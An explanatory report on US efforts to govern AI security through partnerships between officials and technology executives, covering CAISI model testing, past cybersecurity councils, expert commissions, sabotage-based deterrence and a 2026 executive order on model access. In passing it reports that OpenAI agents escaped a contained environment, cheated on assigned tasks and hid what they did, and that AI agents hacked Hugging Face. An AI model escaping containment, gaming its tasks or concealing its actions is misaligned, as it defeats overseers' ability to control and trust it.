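# Governing AI Security by Agreement Between Officials and Technology Executives

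## What does it mean for officials and executives to govern AI security together?

AI security is protection against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence: its misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, the theft of AI models, and models acting outside human control. In the United States, the federal government has pursued it mainly by agreement with the companies that build the technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Other proposals call for expert commissions, or for a standards body that the industry would fund and a government agency would supervise.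 All of these approaches give much of the work to a fairly small group of national security officials and company heads, and people disagree about whether that is wise.

### Why companies are involved at all

A frontier lab is a company that develops frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The few frontier labs are private firms, and each holds the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model, including a thief who copies them. The labs also employ the people who know best how the models work and fail, and they can see what customers ask for. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* mentions a report by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, about users in unnamed countries who had tried to use Claude for research that could help in building biological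 weapons. A company that runs its own model is better placed to notice such requests than an intelligence agency without access to the company's records.

Unlike AI labs, governments have intelligence agencies that collect secret information about what foreign states plan to steal or sabotage, and courts and police that can compel people. A lab can close a suspicious customer's account but cannot arrest the customer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues from this difference that labs face threats from nation-states that no company can counter alone. It calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with the labs and to help pay for protections that a company could not justify commercially. Its ranking of priorities draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who placed better sharing of information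 and incident reports second in importance and public-private partnerships sixth. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs and governments, and they disclose that the company could profit if others follow the advice. That is a reason to discount the ranking somewhat, though the difference in what governments and labs can do does not depend on the survey.

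Cooperation between officials and frontier AI labs is awkward because officials may at some point have to restrain the same companies. In ordinary cybersecurity, the company is the victim of an outside threat. A frontier lab can be a victim too, but its own product can also be the threat. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. In Martin's account, OpenAI had effectively lost control of its agents, which broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing.

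### Elite-led approaches and partnerships

In an elite-led approach, people take part because of the office they hold, the company they run or their reputation, rather than through an election, a seat set by statute or an open call. The term is descriptive and isn't meant as criticism. A public-private partnership is a standing arrangement in which government and companies share information, tasks or decisions.

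Many arrangements are both elite-led and partnerships between government and companies, but an arrangement can be elite-led without being a partnership. If a president asked a dozen retired generals and prize-winning scientists for a report on AI, their commission would be elite-led, but it would not be a partnership because no company would share anything with the government through it. A group made up only of companies would not be a partnership either. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, for example, Goldstein proposes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI form a coalition to lead their industry, with common testing protocols and uniform security practices but no seat for government.

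A partnership can also work without an elite. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share data about cyber threats with the government or with each other. Congress passed it after discussing the need for such a framework with interested parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Cooperation is voluntary, but the terms are set by statute, and a company can rely on them without being invited.

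### Five questions for describing an arrangement

Names such as "accord", "framework" or "council" reveal little about how a body works. Five questions are enough to describe one:

1. Who takes part? It may be a few chief executives, every company above a certain size, or outside scientists and citizens as well.
2. Who writes the standard? The standard is whatever the participants have to do, such as testing a model for certain dangers before release. Companies may write it, or officials, or a legislature.
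3. Who checks compliance? A company that checks itself is in a different position from one that must admit a government inspector. An auditor whom the company pays falls somewhere between.
4. What follows a breach? Sometimes nothing does. Otherwise the answer may be embarrassment, a lost contract, a fine or prosecution.
5. What does the public see? Some bodies publish their reports, and others meet in secret.

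The answers to these questions can vary independently. For example, a committee of famous executives could write a strict standard with heavy penalties, and a legislature could pass a law that nobody enforces. Goldstein answers the first two questions clearly, since the leading companies would join his coalition and write the shared rules. On the third, he asks for "clear reporting requirements" but names no outside inspector, and he proposes no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

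### Telecommunications and cybersecurity before AI

American officials and executives have shared security work of this kind for more than forty years. In September 1982 President Ronald Reagan created the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee by executive order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now helps to run it. According to CISA's *President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee Fact Sheet* (2023), the reasons for creating the committee included the breakup of the telephone company AT&T and the government's growing reliance on commercial communications. The president may appoint up to 30 senior executives, who meet quarterly and give advice. In 2023 a Microsoft vice president chaired the committee, and its members included executives from AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and Intel.

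The committee cannot issue orders, so there is nothing to enforce, but its advice has had effects. CISA, which sponsors the committee, credits it with a coordination center for emergency communications and a system that gives certain telecommunications services priority in installation and repair. Both exist, though the account of the committee's role comes from its own sponsor. President Trump extended the committee to September 30, 2027, in the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

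The Enduring Security Framework is closer to what people now propose for AI, because it handles secret information. It grew out of informal roundtables that the deputy secretary of defense held with industry, and its steering group first met in January 2009. Its own booklet (Enduring Security Framework, 2024) describes three layers. At the top, the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security, the director of national intelligence and the chief executives of member companies set the strategy. Below them is an operations group, whose leaders include the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and company technology chiefs. In the third layer, panels of specialists work out how to counter particular threats.

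Chief executives came to Washington two or three times a year and received a top-secret clearance for one day, according to WYSU's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012). At a session in the spring of 2010, officials told them, "We can turn your computer into a brick." The officials were referring to a flaw in firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware. Computer makers already knew of the flaw but had not realized that an attacker could use it to get into a machine and destroy it. After the briefing they changed their designs, and no damage occurred.

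This is about as good a case for closed cooperation as the record offers. The government knew what the flaw allowed, the companies could repair it, and a public warning might have alerted attackers. But the account relies on what participants said, and outsiders had little chance to judge the framework's other work at the time. The framework released no public product under its name until May 2021, more than twelve years after it began. Its membership was also a problem. WYSU noted that the framework reached only a select few executives, while much threat information stayed secret from everyone else.

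Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) were meant to reach further. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, President Clinton's administration introduced the idea in a directive of May 22, 1998, and the government then asked each sector of critical infrastructure (systems a country depends on, such as power, water and banking) to set up its own center. The first opened in 1999, and telecommunications had one by early 2000. According to a fact sheet from the telecommunications committee, NSTAC, a center was meant to be a private body that gathers reports of weaknesses and intrusions, analyzes them, removes sensitive details and passes the result to the industry. The centers circulate warnings but do not police their members.

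Such bodies can depend on legal arrangements that a single official has the power to end or change. For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and agencies talk without some of the duties that federal law puts on advisory committees, such as holding open meetings. The Enduring Security Framework operated under the council's authority, according to NSA's *Enduring Security Framework*. In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished the council, and the oil and natural gas sector was among those that cut back their sharing with the government, according to FDD (2026). A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in mid-2026. The department exempted it from the advisory committee law altogether, as CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported, so its meetings do not have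 to be open to the public.

A statute is harder to abolish, but it can still expire. The 2015 information-sharing law had a ten-year limit. It lapsed briefly in the fall of 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress has since kept it in force with short extensions. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, who wants the law to address free speech concerns, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal. Industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software weaknesses that AI makes easier to exploit.

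### Disputed responsibility

By the 2010s, companies were doing a lot of security work that resembled a government's. Eichensehr's *Public-Private Cybersecurity* examines four examples: breaking up criminals' networks of infected computers, repairing software flaws, identifying the states behind attacks, and defending private networks against those states. This raises the question of who is accountable when such work falls short.

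Carr (2016), in *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, found that American and British leaders had called partnership the cornerstone or hub of their strategies without making clear what it entailed. Carr analyzed both countries' strategy documents and, over 18 months, interviewed officials, infrastructure operators and security firms. Politicians were reluctant to impose tougher security by law, and companies were just as reluctant to accept liability for national security. Companies would spend on protection as long as preventing an outage cost less than suffering one, but they regarded defense against terrorists and hostile states as the government's job. American officials maintained that the private sector should take the lead in protecting its own networks. Carr calls the result disputed responsibility, although official language had promised that responsibility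 would be shared.

Figures from the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, give this point some support. In 2010 it asked how far five sectors met the government's expectations. Four met them to a great or moderate degree in carrying out agreed plans and recommendations. The fifth, information technology, showed little or no commitment to doing so. It reached the "great/moderate" level on only one of ten criteria, technical expertise.

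The study has limits. Carr relies more on documents than on private-sector interviews because the interviewees were anonymous, the two countries are much alike, and the figures are old. But the frontier labs grew out of the information technology industry, and anyone designing a voluntary scheme for AI would want to guard against the combination of high skill and weak commitment. Carr cites work by the policy scholar Pauline Vaillancourt Rosenau on what helps partnerships succeed, including clear lines of responsibility, incentives for the partners and some monitoring of progress. An arrangement with no compliance checks and no consequences for a breach lacks at least two of these.

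### Three alternatives, and the events so far

The main alternatives to agreement between officials and executives are binding law, international institutions and public AI. Binding law would require every developer it covers to meet a standard, whether or not the developer consents, and would penalize violations. International institutions would set or check rules across borders, perhaps on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called compelling in 2024. Public AI means models or computing capacity that public bodies own, fund or direct for public purposes. Some of the interest in these alternatives comes from fear of regulatory capture, the steering of rules toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's.

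Goldstein dates the first wide anxiety about control of AI to 2023. The main events since then are these:

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. Days later, thousands of scientists and technology leaders call for a six-month moratorium on the development of advanced models.
- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
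- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- March 2025: The Department of Homeland Security abolishes the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Fall 2025: The 2015 cyber information-sharing law lapses for the first time.
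- January 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes a long essay on the dangers of AI.
- Summer 2026: AI agents hack Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security sets up ANCHOR-CI.
- September 12–13, 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agree.
- September 29, 2026: Executives of six companies sign the Accord.
- October 4, 2026: President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force under the director of national intelligence.
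- November 1, 2026: Thirty-five business associations ask Congress to extend the information-sharing law through 2035, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.
- December 11, 2026: The law's current extension is due to run out.

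## Why do some former officials and executives say people like them should lead?

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, made a blunt argument from expertise, telling NBC that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" with AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he expected early government rules to be too restrictive and preferred an agreement among the leading companies to avoid a race to the bottom. Five months later Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar and former assistant secretary of defense, made a more careful case for leadership by people with experience like theirs.

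### Kissinger and Allison's argument

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, start from the history of nuclear weapons. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The unconstrained advance of AI could be catastrophic, and the danger is serious enough that governments must act before anyone fully understands it.
2. Great powers do not give up a technology that a rival might use to threaten their survival. A long pause, a ban or a global controlling body would require them to, and similar proposals for nuclear weapons failed.
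3. Rivals can still agree on narrower restraints when both gain, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
4. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but companies lead in AI. Those companies are in fierce competition and will give national interests too little weight.
5. AI moves too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took, and inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles.
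6. The main American companies nevertheless recognize that they have duties to the country and to humanity as well as to shareholders.
7. Leaders in government and business must therefore act now, first at home and then with China.

The essay asks for action at three levels:

- Each company that develops new models, or has the computing capacity to train them, would set up a group to study the human and geopolitical implications of its work.
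- The president and Congress would establish a national commission of "distinguished nonpartisan former leaders" from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies.
- The American and Chinese presidents would meet and then create an advisory group of AI scientists and others from both countries. Its model is Track II dialogue, meaning talks between unofficial but well-connected people from rival countries.

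Kissinger and Allison wanted the commission to propose mandatory safeguards. These included requiring companies to stress-test new models for extreme risks before release, and continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train such models. Former leaders would draft the rules, but only Congress or an agency with legal power could make them binding. The essay therefore doesn't argue for self-regulation, though it leaves open who would inspect the companies and what would happen to one that broke the rules.

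Two of the premises are hard to reconcile. If competition makes companies certain to neglect national interests, their sense of responsibility offers little assurance, and a review group inside a company would answer to the executives who face that competition. The evidence for this sense of responsibility is also thin, consisting of the companies' own guidelines and a joint pledge at the White House in July 2023. The premises support mandatory safeguards much better than they support review groups. But the argument doesn't show that former leaders, rather than agency scientists or legislative staff, should draft those safeguards. Its only support for that is a precedent, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired.

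Allison returned to the subject in 2024, after a week of off-the-record talks between former officials and business leaders at the Aspen Strategy Group. *The National Insecurity of AI* concludes that nobody knows how likely the worst risks are or what to do about them. It also dismisses a government takeover of the labs as "sheer fantasy" given how little Americans trust their government.

### A partnership to study what enemies could build

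In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose a much more detailed partnership. They aired some of its ideas at an Aspen Strategy Group conference in July 2024. Philip Zelikow is a former diplomat who has directed three national commissions. His co-authors are Schmidt; Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and a board member of the AI company Inflection AI.

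These former officials and executives argue that companies test their products for the harm customers might do with them, but have no commercial reason to find out what a hostile state could build on purpose. Governments do have a reason, but they lack the staff and computing power, and the former officials and executives see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies in the foreseeable future.

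Zelikow and colleagues proposed that each government give one institution the lead in evaluating the most serious threats. They favored the American and British AI safety institutes (the American one is now CAISI). Evaluators would work inside and outside the labs while protecting the labs' trade secrets. Besides testing commercial products, they would develop some models, with the companies' help, specifically for their capacity to do terrible harm. Zelikow and colleagues compared this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous pathogens to counter them. The work would show which countermeasures a country needs and what signs might reveal that an enemy was developing such models.

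In return, the companies could get benefits such as long-term contracts, faster permits for data centers and help in defending them. Published guidance on safe practice could also give them a "safe harbor", so that a company that followed it could more easily persuade a court that it had acted reasonably. The president could force companies to take part under the Defense Production Act, which also allows the government to claim scarce chips and demand information, but the authors would rather not rely on coercion.

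They do limit the partnership's power. The evaluators would not regulate the industry, and they would not weigh a model's risks against its benefits: "Democratic governance should do that." Companies that receive special government support should not be able to use it to gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

The paper is fairly open about the risk that a government relying on a few companies for its defense would have an interest in their profits, and that its evaluators might then hesitate to publish a finding that could ruin one of them. Zelikow and colleagues want evaluators who can judge the companies' work for themselves, because companies "should not grade their own homework", but they concede that nearly all the safety institutes were short of money at the time. The lawyer Ben Winters had already made the broader objection about Schmidt's role in public life. In *Playing Both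 Sides* (2022), he argues that Congress should pay for expertise inside government so that it need not rely on outside groups with conflicts of interest. That would be slow and would not close the gap in computing power, but it would reduce the dependence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt's other proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), is more about rival states than about companies. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang was then the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI labs. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* summarizes the plan's three parts as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation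 means keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors by securing chips, information and AI systems. Competitiveness includes making more AI chips at home.

The deterrence part, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, has attracted most of the debate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might invent weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project first. They could do so because the largest data centers are hard to hide or bury, security at most labs is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. If every state expects sabotage, states have little reason to race to build superintelligence.

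The most plausible route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Under MAIM, a recursion is therefore the activity most worth deterring. States would say beforehand what they would not tolerate, begin with milder interference, and escalate only if the rival continued. In time, inspections and other verification could replace much of the spying and sabotage.

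Critics have attacked nearly every step. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might attack too early on bad intelligence, or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That's true, but states need better information to follow a doctrine that specifies when to attack than one that doesn't, and the verification Hendrycks and Khoja hope for doesn't exist yet. Kissinger and Allison thought AI's deployment was difficult to observe. Satellites can spot a large data center, but they can't show whether the AI systems running inside it are designing more advanced ones.

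Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that halts its program is about as badly off as one whose program is sabotaged, since both lose the program. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if it slowed the rival, pushed it toward less risky methods and made it spend heavily on protection. This reply is sensible, but it makes the weaker claim that the threat would slow a race rather than prevent one.

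Protecting AI labs also carries risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If labs became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. That advice is hard to reconcile with the common wish among security officials to protect model weights from theft.

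Timing is also in dispute. Wildeford is skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so neither may be able to gain a decisive lead. David Abecassis suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the first point that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and to the second that most projections have it taking months to years. These replies are compatible, but MAIM needs a recursion, which nobody has yet observed, to be fast enough to frighten rivals and slow enough to let them act.

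Executives would have no formal role in MAIM, but an elite would still lead it. A few officials would judge from secret intelligence whether a rival had gone too far, and legislators and the public could do little to check them before an attack.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Kissinger and Allison's model for their commission was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created by law in 2018 to study how the country should advance AI for its security and defense. Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed its 15 members, according to Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Schmidt was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The members also included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

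The commission could only advise, but Congress put 19 of its recommendations into the 2021 defense authorization act, a commission spokesperson told The Batch for its article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. This happened before the commission published its final report in March 2021. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, noted that several more went into the next year's act. That act also required reports and briefings on the Defense Department's response to the recommendations, including the funding for each activity, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. The Batch also says that the recommendations entered more than 190 laws in a single year. This is hard to believe, because the commission itself, which had no reason to understate its influence, spoke in September 2021 of "hundreds of bills--some already law".

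Much of the advice was to spend more. The final report called for the government to put $40 billion into AI as a "modest down payment" and recommended raising federal AI spending to $32 billion a year by 2026. Winters, who worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complains that the commission praised privacy and accountability but made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals from harm. Some of that emphasis came from Congress, which had asked how to advance AI, so the executives are only partly responsible for it.

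Schmidt's investments made the advice look worse. According to Winters, Schmidt's financial disclosure was 38 pages long, far longer than any other commissioner's, and the public could not see any of it. He was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defense secretary about press reports that companies Schmidt had invested in had won multimillion-dollar defense contracts. *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), published by her office, adds that Schmidt and his partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies, and that the Senate's defense bill had set aside $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.

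The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) reported that in 2019, while Schmidt was warning about Chinese AI, his foundation invested nearly $17 million in a fund that fed into a Chinese private equity group with many AI holdings. Emails the project obtained also show an employee of Schmidt's private venture asking commission staff to suggest people he might meet "in a personal capacity" in China. The project thinks the request may have broken ethics rules. Schmidt's organizations declined to comment or did not respond.

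None of this shows that Schmidt broke the law, or that the commission would have given different advice under another chair. Many people without AI investments also wanted more federal spending on AI. But the public could not judge for itself while the disclosure was secret. An adviser who urges the government to buy more of what he invests in needs closer scrutiny than most advisers.

For a while, outsiders could see little of the commission's work either. In September 2019, EPIC asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. By EPIC's count, the commission had held more than a dozen meetings and received over 100 briefings in the previous six months. The commission did not comply, and EPIC sued. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden held that the Freedom of Information Act applied, so the commission had to release past records on request. In June 2020, the U.S. District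 Court for the District of Columbia held in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the law on federal advisory committees applied as well, so the commission also had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers. The commission held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, and by then it had given EPIC thousands of pages of records, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020).

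Congress could have exempted the commission from these duties but did not, so the statute gave outsiders legal rights that EPIC could enforce. However, the commission held its first public meeting almost two years after it was created, and by then Congress had already received a first set of recommendations.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

A later body had more famous members but much less influence. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Other members included the heads of Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman and Occidental Petroleum, civil rights leaders, academics, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland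 security, chaired the board.

The board's main product was a voluntary framework that the department published in November 2024. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and infrastructure operators should keep monitoring the AI systems they use. In January 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees, and the board ended after about nine months.

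The board didn't last long enough to show whether its advice was any good. It did include people who were likely to challenge the executives, unlike the usual picture of an elite body. But the executive branch had created it, so a new administration could end it without asking Congress. Congress had set up the commission for a fixed term, and it lasted long enough to finish its report.

### Does expertise justify a vote?

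These arguments use "expertise" to mean both the labs' technical knowledge of their models, which officials need, and judgment about how much risk of a blackout or an epidemic a country should accept in return for faster medical research. Knowing how to train a model does not entitle anyone to make that judgment for other people. Schmidt treated the two as the same in 2023, when he said that outsiders understood AI too poorly to decide where the "reasonable boundaries" lay. Nineteen months later he signed *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which distinguishes between them and says democratic government should balance the risks and benefits.

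A government can get the facts without giving executives a vote, because it can require companies to hand over test results, report incidents and answer questions. Zelikow and colleagues say that the president already has broad authority to demand information from any company in the field. American law also distinguishes advising from deciding. In the EPIC case, Judge McFadden found that the commission lacked "substantial independent authority", which in the precedents he reviewed depended on investigative power and the power to make final, binding decisions. One of those precedents concerned expert panels that reviewed grant applications and might greatly influence the agency, which still made the awards itself.

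In practice, the difference between advising and deciding can be small. The commission had no power to decide anything, but Congress quickly adopted many of its ideas. Advisers can influence policy without a vote, so their investments matter.

One reply from advocates of a larger role is that a duty to inform works only if somebody in government can understand the information and knows what to ask for. Zelikow and colleagues note that most of the people and money for evaluating AI are in a handful of companies. A reluctant company might also disclose only what its lawyers thought necessary, while a partner could warn officials about a problem they had never considered. This is a good reply, at least until governments hire more specialists. It supports placing technical staff alongside officials and building up government's own testers, which Zelikow and colleagues want anyway, but it does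 not obviously support giving chief executives a say in how much risk is acceptable.

Kissinger and Allison would reply that events may move faster than a legislature, and that people who already know the technology can act sooner. Yet the commission they took as their model needed more than two and a half years to produce a final report. Speed matters most in an emergency, such as the theft of model weights or the escape of AI agents from a test environment. The company's engineers will probably act first then, whatever the law says about who is in charge. That is a reason to agree on emergency procedures beforehand, but it has little to do with who should write the rules in ordinary times.

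Allison admits that nobody knows how likely the worst dangers are, which further weakens the argument from expertise. Executives know less about this than their position suggests, and Zelikow and colleagues observe that when technology accelerated in the past, the pioneers were often the most surprised. Executives' guesses are worth considering, but so are those of independent scientists with no money at stake.

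Perhaps the most awkward argument for defenders of ordinary democratic control is that elected politicians are not neutral either. Allison writes that they constantly raise money from wealthy people and companies, whose interests they then have to take into account. He uses this to explain why Washington will not nationalize the labs, and he may well be right. But it is a poor reason to give company heads a formal role as well, since some of them already influence politicians as donors.

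## What do companies and security agencies share with each other?

Officials and AI companies already share a good deal with each other. Labs let government testers use models before their public release, and the testers tell the labs about weaknesses they find. One lab has also given chosen defenders early access to a model that is very good at hacking. Almost all of this sharing is voluntary, and outsiders see little of it.

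### Testing at CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI made testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

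Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers find out whether a model that refuses a question about nerve agents could otherwise answer it correctly. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. A weapons specialist can therefore compare a model's answers with secret information that the lab doesn't have.

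The labs get help in return. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies said the testers had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Egan, Michaels and Withers conclude in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report, that the cooperation has gone beyond testing. The evidence comes from the companies themselves, though they seem to have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own defenses.

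The public learns much less than the companies and agencies do. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that labs had yet to release, but it announced this without naming the models or giving results. It did publish an evaluation in September 2025 that compared leading American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive, more vulnerable to certain attacks and inclined to promote Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI needs the goodwill of the labs that lend it their models, but it didn't need DeepSeek's. A report on an unreleased model could expose trade secrets or show attackers the model's weaknesses. These are decent reasons to keep it private, but they are weaker once the model is on sale. Without results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests have ever changed a lab's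 plans unless the lab says so.

CAISI also has little money compared with the companies it tests. Egan and colleagues report that it received only $10–20 million of NIST's nearly $1.1 billion for fiscal year 2025, while the British institute was due to get $88 million for 2026. The highest salary in NIST's budget for AI evaluation was $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus equity, for a job on its own evaluation team. Egan and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI $59.2 million a year, which would help, but CAISI would still be competing for staff with companies that can pay far more.

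### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration began seeking a more formal arrangement after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Officials disagreed about how far to go. An early draft of an executive order would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. President Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May because he worried the order would weaken the United States against China.

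The order he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is milder. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's advanced cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests.
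3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its confidentiality and intellectual property and limit how the government uses it.
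5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline at any point. Despite the broader name, only cyber capabilities count toward the definition. A model excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

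Giving the decision to the NSA makes sense in one way, because the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it knows what a skilled attacker can do. But the NSA also spies through software flaws and can use the ones nobody has fixed, so the limits on how the government may use a model are important.

Under the order, the 30 days come before trusted partners get access, because developers would give the government access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access. Press accounts differ on the timing. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* put the 30 days before public release, while Tom's Hardware puts them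 before any wider release.

The longest period the order mentions for the government's access is thirty days, and it doesn't require anyone to wait that long. It also sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's. A lab could give the NSA ten days with a model, then open it to a group of banks and software makers, and sell it to everybody a week or six months later.

The order also doesn't create a licensing requirement. Section 3 states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials therefore can't use this section as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but Congress could still pass one, and agencies keep their existing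 legal powers.

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a briefing on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, though, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays reporting by Axios. The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, but the government does not have to publish test results or say which companies have taken part.

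Keeping the benchmarks secret is easy to defend, because the tests may describe real attacks and a developer who knew them could train a model to score just under the threshold. It's harder to see why the procedures should be secret. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to join, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on companies volunteering.

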